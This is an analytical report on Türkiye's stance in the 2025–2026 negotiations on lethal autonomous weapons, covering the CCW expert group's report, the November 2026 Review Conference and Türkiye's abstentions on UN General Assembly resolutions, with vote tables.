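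The final text omits the ban on using autonomous weapons against people. ICRC (2026) had also urged states to keep the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34 of the July draft. Türkiye listed three of those four paragraphs, as numbered in early September, among the clauses it accepts only as existing law. Brazil said afterwards that the GGE had diluted the language on prohibitions, and the Red Cross called it a "missed opportunity" that the report mostly recalls general rules without telling developers and soldiers how to apply them.

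Ireland listed other safeguards that had disappeared from the text: predictability, reliability, traceability and legal reviews of weapons after modification. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise material changes to mission and target parameters. That loss weakens the Turkish argument, since authorising the parameters before launch protects civilians only if the software cannot widen them during the mission. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute changes to the text but did not name them, so there is no basis for attributing the cuts to Türkiye.

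### Whether the drone industry explains the policy

Türkiye ended its statement by saying that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities or require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

India voiced a similar worry about research, and asked states not to stigmatise new technologies. But no state asked for source code or training data in the debates of 7 and 8 September. The closest request came from an observer organisation, Maat for Peace, which wanted full traceability of algorithmic decisions and the transfer of technology to developing countries. The United States proposed only voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. States also conduct their own weapons reviews, so a duty to conduct them would not oblige STM to show its software to foreigners. The reservation guards against a demand that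 a future treaty might contain, but treaty supporters can accommodate the reservation without giving up their main aims.

The evidence that Türkiye opposes a treaty in order to protect its drone makers is circumstantial. STM has close ties to the state and wants to export. Türkiye's reservations also suit STM's single-operator swarm, which the company presented in May 2026. Less than four months later, Türkiye put on record that control need not be constant or direct.

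All of this is inference. In the statement, Turkish officials opposed a treaty on the grounds that talks are most productive in the CCW by consensus, and that any document should record what states already agree on. They also said the set of elements should leave industry alone, but did not give this as their reason for opposing a treaty.

Industrial interest cannot fully explain Türkiye's position. The country's reluctance to take on new obligations in the law of war dates back to Additional Protocol I, which is four decades older than the Kargu. Other countries with arms industries have also taken different positions. France told the preparatory meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, and Norway and Brazil were pressing for one. The military value of drones that can operate despite jamming may matter to Türkiye as much as exports. Industrial interest is probably part of the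 explanation, but only evidence from inside the government could show how large a part.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's report went to the Seventh Review Conference, where the parties had to decide what to do with it. Türkiye did not speak in the general exchange of views at the preparatory meeting on 7 September, or in the next day's debate on autonomous weapons. Ireland noted that, the week before, a majority of the convention's parties had called for negotiations, in joint statements by Brazil for 47 states and by Algeria for the African parties. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026) records Panama's complaint that states were using consensus as a veto.

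The conference opened on 16 November with a video message from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. He asked states to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, published its latest count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In August, its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had counted more than 70 states as ready to negotiate. The higher figure shows how isolated opponents would be in a vote, but not that nearly 30 governments changed their minds in three months, because supporting a treaty is a looser test than being ready to negotiate one.

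There was no vote in Geneva. On 20 November Euronews' *Rusya BM'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için müzakereyi engelliyor* (2026) reported that Russia was blocking negotiations. Türkiye also opposes a treaty, but that does not make it responsible for the deadlock.

Turkish media gave contrasting but compatible accounts of the result. Haberler's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için iki yıllık hukuki metin süreci başlatıldı* (2026) reported that the 128 parties had agreed on two years of work towards an international legal text. Kaya (2026), in *Cenevre’de otonom silah görüşmeleri anlaşmazlıkla sonuçlandı*, reported that the conference had failed to agree on negotiations for a binding ban. The parties adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 but left the instrument's legal force open.

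The new mandate gives Türkiye most of what it asked for in September, since the work stays in the CCW, proceeds by consensus and does not have to end in a treaty. But drafting an instrument goes further than listing elements for one, and the result could still be binding. Türkiye had said that the GGE's work should not be a step toward a binding instrument. It could have blocked the mandate but did not, and it will also be able to block the finished text when the parties decide on it.

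## Türkiye's votes on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly

Unlike the GGE, the UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a state can oppose a resolution or abstain but cannot block one that most of the 193 members want. The Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, votes on each draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes again some weeks later. These resolutions are not binding, but they can set up talks, request reports and keep a subject on the agenda.

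In 2023, 2024 and 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution titled "Lethal autonomous weapons systems". Türkiye abstained each time.

### What the three resolutions asked for

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (resolution 78/241, 2023) was mild. It did not call for a treaty, though it recognised the Secretary-General's New Agenda for Peace, a policy paper in which he had recommended one. The Assembly stressed an urgent need to deal with the concerns about these weapons, "in particular" through the GGE. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and to report back at the next session. It also put the subject on its agenda for 2024. A government that wanted to keep the subject in the CCW could object to the agenda item, because it gave a continuing role to a body where opponents have no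 veto.

Resolution 79/62 moved some of the discussion to New York. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the mandate for talks there in 2025, which would include all states for the first time. The talks opened on 12 May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, which overlap heavily with the GGE's work. A Russian delegate later complained that a limited number of states had only repeated well-known positions at the consultations, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

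Resolution 80/57 was the first of the three to refer so directly to possible negotiations. The draft, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". It also noted the Secretary-General's calls for a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Türkiye opposes such an instrument, so it had more reason to reject these passages than the rest of the text.

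### Who voted with Türkiye

The table gives votes in favour, against and abstaining, in that order. The last two columns refer to the full Assembly.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against | Abstaining with Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, 22 December 2023 | 164-5-8 | 152-4-11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, United Arab Emirates |
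| 79/62, 2 December 2024 | 161-3-13 | 166-3-15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | China, Estonia, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Ukraine |
| 80/57, 1 December 2025 | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia |

UN General Assembly records, including *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), list each country's votes for the first two years. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists those for 2025. Türkiye also abstained in the First Committee in 2023, as CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reported, and again in 2025.

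Only China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained on all three resolutions in the full Assembly. India voted against the first resolution, abstained on the second and supported the third in the First Committee. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third, and Israel went from abstaining to voting against.

Türkiye's votes also set it apart from its NATO allies, most clearly in 2023, when every other member voted in favour. In 2024 Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states also abstained. In 2025 Poland was the only ally to abstain with Türkiye, while the United States voted no.

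The First Committee voted again in October 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number in favour, but that total does not show how Türkiye voted. Without an official roll call, Türkiye's vote is unclear, as is whether the full Assembly has voted on the resolution. Türkiye's three earlier abstentions are not enough to assume a fourth, given how often other states have changed their votes.

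### The votes on single passages

States can ask for a separate vote on any paragraph of a draft, which lets a government object to one passage without rejecting the rest. In 2025 the United States, Iran and Russia requested such votes on the autonomous weapons draft. The First Committee voted separately on eight preamble paragraphs, which give the background, and three operative paragraphs, which contain the Assembly's requests and decisions.

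The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records that Türkiye abstained in all 11 votes on the autonomous weapons draft. Poland also had reservations about the draft, and the United States opposed it, but both were more selective in their votes.

| Passage of the 2025 draft | Result | Poland | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 | 144-1-9 | Abstained | For |
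| Affirms that international law applies | 140-0-9 | For | For |
| Mentions humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns | 144-0-8 | For | For |
| Warns of an arms race and of weapons spreading | 143-0-8 | For | For |
| Links the subject to wider talks on military AI | 140-2-8 | For | For |
| Recognises the work of the Red Cross, civil society and others | 142-0-8 | For | For |
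| Notes the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | 135-3-14 | Abstained | Against |
| Notes the 2025 consultations with appreciation | 137-1-15 | Abstained | Against |
| Encourages further exchanges between states | 142-0-10 | For | For |
| Asks the CCW to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 135-5-13 | For | Against |
| Puts the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda | 140-4-8 | Abstained | Against |

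Poland voted much as one would expect of a government that mainly wants to protect the CCW. It accepted the general principles and even the prospect of negotiations in the CCW, but withheld support from the passages that gave the Assembly a continuing role. The American votes fit a government that opposes a treaty and further work in New York but does not object to the principles.

Türkiye's votes show no such pattern. It did not support the paragraph stating that international law applies to autonomous weapons, although its case in Geneva relies on existing law being sufficient. The wording might explain this, since the paragraph also covers human rights law and international criminal law. Human rights law is probably not the reason, because on the same day Türkiye supported two paragraphs of another draft that, according to Russia, applied it to military AI. International criminal law is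 a possible reason, since the 2023 resolution did not mention it by name.

It is also possible that Turkish diplomats simply decided to abstain on everything connected with the draft. Türkiye, China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were the only countries to abstain on the 2025 draft and each of the 11 paragraphs, and the same four had abstained in the Assembly every year. If Türkiye did decide to abstain on everything, the votes are weak evidence of what it thought of any particular sentence.

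The committee took no separate vote on two of the paragraphs closest to Türkiye's own position, one about the urgent need to address autonomous weapons within the CCW and one that stresses the role of humans in the use of force. Türkiye could have requested those votes, but states normally do so when they want to contest a passage.

### The resolution on military AI

The Assembly has also adopted resolutions on military uses of AI in general, titled "Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security". The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the first in 2024, and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239. The 2025 version, resolution 80/58, passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions.

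Türkiye supported this draft from the start of the 2025 process. The UN General Assembly lists it among the states on whose behalf the Netherlands and South Korea submitted the draft. In the First Committee, Türkiye voted for the draft as a whole and for all 14 paragraphs that were voted on separately. China also supported the draft, while Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained.

The main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to all states. The Assembly created these talks by majority vote, outside the CCW. Türkiye still supported the paragraph that set them up, but abstained on the paragraph that expressed appreciation for the New York consultations on autonomous weapons. Türkiye therefore does not generally object to the Assembly organising talks on military technology.

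The purpose of the talks probably mattered more. Introducing the AI draft, the Dutch delegate described a gradual approach and said, "We do not presume a fixed endpoint," according to UN Transcripts. The draft on autonomous weapons, by contrast, pointed to negotiations. Location may also have played a part, since the exchanges on AI were to take place in Geneva, where the CCW meets, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Türkiye also abstained on the passage asking the CCW to prepare for negotiations.

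Belarus drew the opposite conclusion about the AI draft. Its delegate said that the GGE and the CCW already existed to deal with these issues, so Belarus would abstain on the whole text and on every paragraph put to a vote. Belarus also complained that the draft did not define its key concepts. Its statement shows that a blanket abstention can express a preference for the CCW, and that a government can explain this in a couple of minutes. It also suggests that a state determined to keep all such talks in the CCW would have had trouble supporting the draft that Türkiye co-sponsored.

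### Responsible use and human control

Türkiye's support for the AI resolution fits its involvement in REAIM, a series of international meetings on responsible AI in the military domain. The Netherlands hosted the first summit in February 2023, with South Korea as co-organiser. Türkiye hosted a workshop in Istanbul in May 2024, which it mentioned in its working paper to the CCW's parties.

Russia objected to the AI draft partly because of this process. Its delegate said that two paragraphs promoted "non inclusive regional formats", above all the summits on responsible military AI. The delegate also called responsible use an exclusively Western approach with criteria unknown to humanitarian law. Türkiye voted for the two paragraphs that Russia linked to the summits and the two it linked to responsible use. On this subject, Türkiye's policy is close to its NATO allies' and far from Russia's,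 although Türkiye and Russia both oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons.

In its general statement to the First Committee in 2025, Türkiye called lethal autonomous weapons systems "a matter of strategic importance". It also committed itself to using AI responsibly, with ethical safeguards, respect for international law and "meaningful human control". Türkiye used that last phrase for a principle that should guide the development of AI, whereas treaty supporters often use it for the standard they want to make binding. The following September, Türkiye told the GGE that references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing law.

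The two statements can be reconciled, because a government may endorse a principle and still refuse to make it a separate legal duty. But the 2025 statement is a poor guide to how Türkiye would vote. Turkish diplomats did not mention in it a treaty, the GGE or the coming resolution, and someone who read only that passage might have expected them to support the draft.

The speech also does not suggest that Türkiye dislikes binding arms control in general. In it, Türkiye called the treaty banning nuclear tests a cornerstone of disarmament and urged the remaining states to help bring it into force. Türkiye also co-sponsored that year's resolution on the test ban.

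### What the abstentions mean

Türkiye's votes may reflect a consistent preference for the CCW and for non-binding principles. Türkiye may instead be abstaining to stay free of new constraints without openly opposing a popular resolution.

The best evidence of Türkiye's reasons would be an explanation of vote, a short speech that a delegation usually gives just before or after a vote. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists Russia, Iran, the United States, Austria, Liberia, Indonesia, China, Israel and India as speakers on the autonomous weapons draft, but not Türkiye. The United Kingdom also spoke for a group of states that the list does not name, so Türkiye might have joined that statement. The roll calls from 2023 and 2024 record how Türkiye voted, but not why.

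Turkish diplomats did explain their position on a different draft at the same meeting. UN Transcripts records that they opened the afternoon by commenting on two paragraphs about the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that also works by consensus, and reaffirmed its value. This indirectly supports the view that Türkiye prefers forums where it has a veto, but it does not explain the vote on autonomous weapons.

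Türkiye has stated in writing that it prefers the CCW, but this preference explains only part of its voting record. The 2023 resolution favoured the GGE and asked for little more than a report, and the United States, Britain and France all supported it. In 2025 Poland objected to the Assembly's role but still voted for the CCW to continue its work. Türkiye's support for the AI exchanges also shows that it will accept talks outside the CCW when nobody has named a treaty as a possible result.

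Argentina, Belarus, Israel, Russia and the United States voted against the passage on future negotiations, and the second reading explains why Türkiye did not. But Türkiye was not hiding its opposition, because less than a year later it asked the GGE to put that opposition on the record. It may have seen no need to vote against a resolution that was certain to pass and could not bind it.

The votes best fit a policy of supporting general principles and open-ended talks while withholding support from anything that leads towards a treaty on autonomous weapons. They don't show whether the motive is legal caution, military advantage or the drone industry. None of the three resolutions started treaty negotiations. In November 2026 the CCW's parties agreed only to more talks without a firm commitment, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).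 A proposal to open negotiations through the Assembly, where Türkiye has no veto, would be a harder test of whether it is content to abstain.
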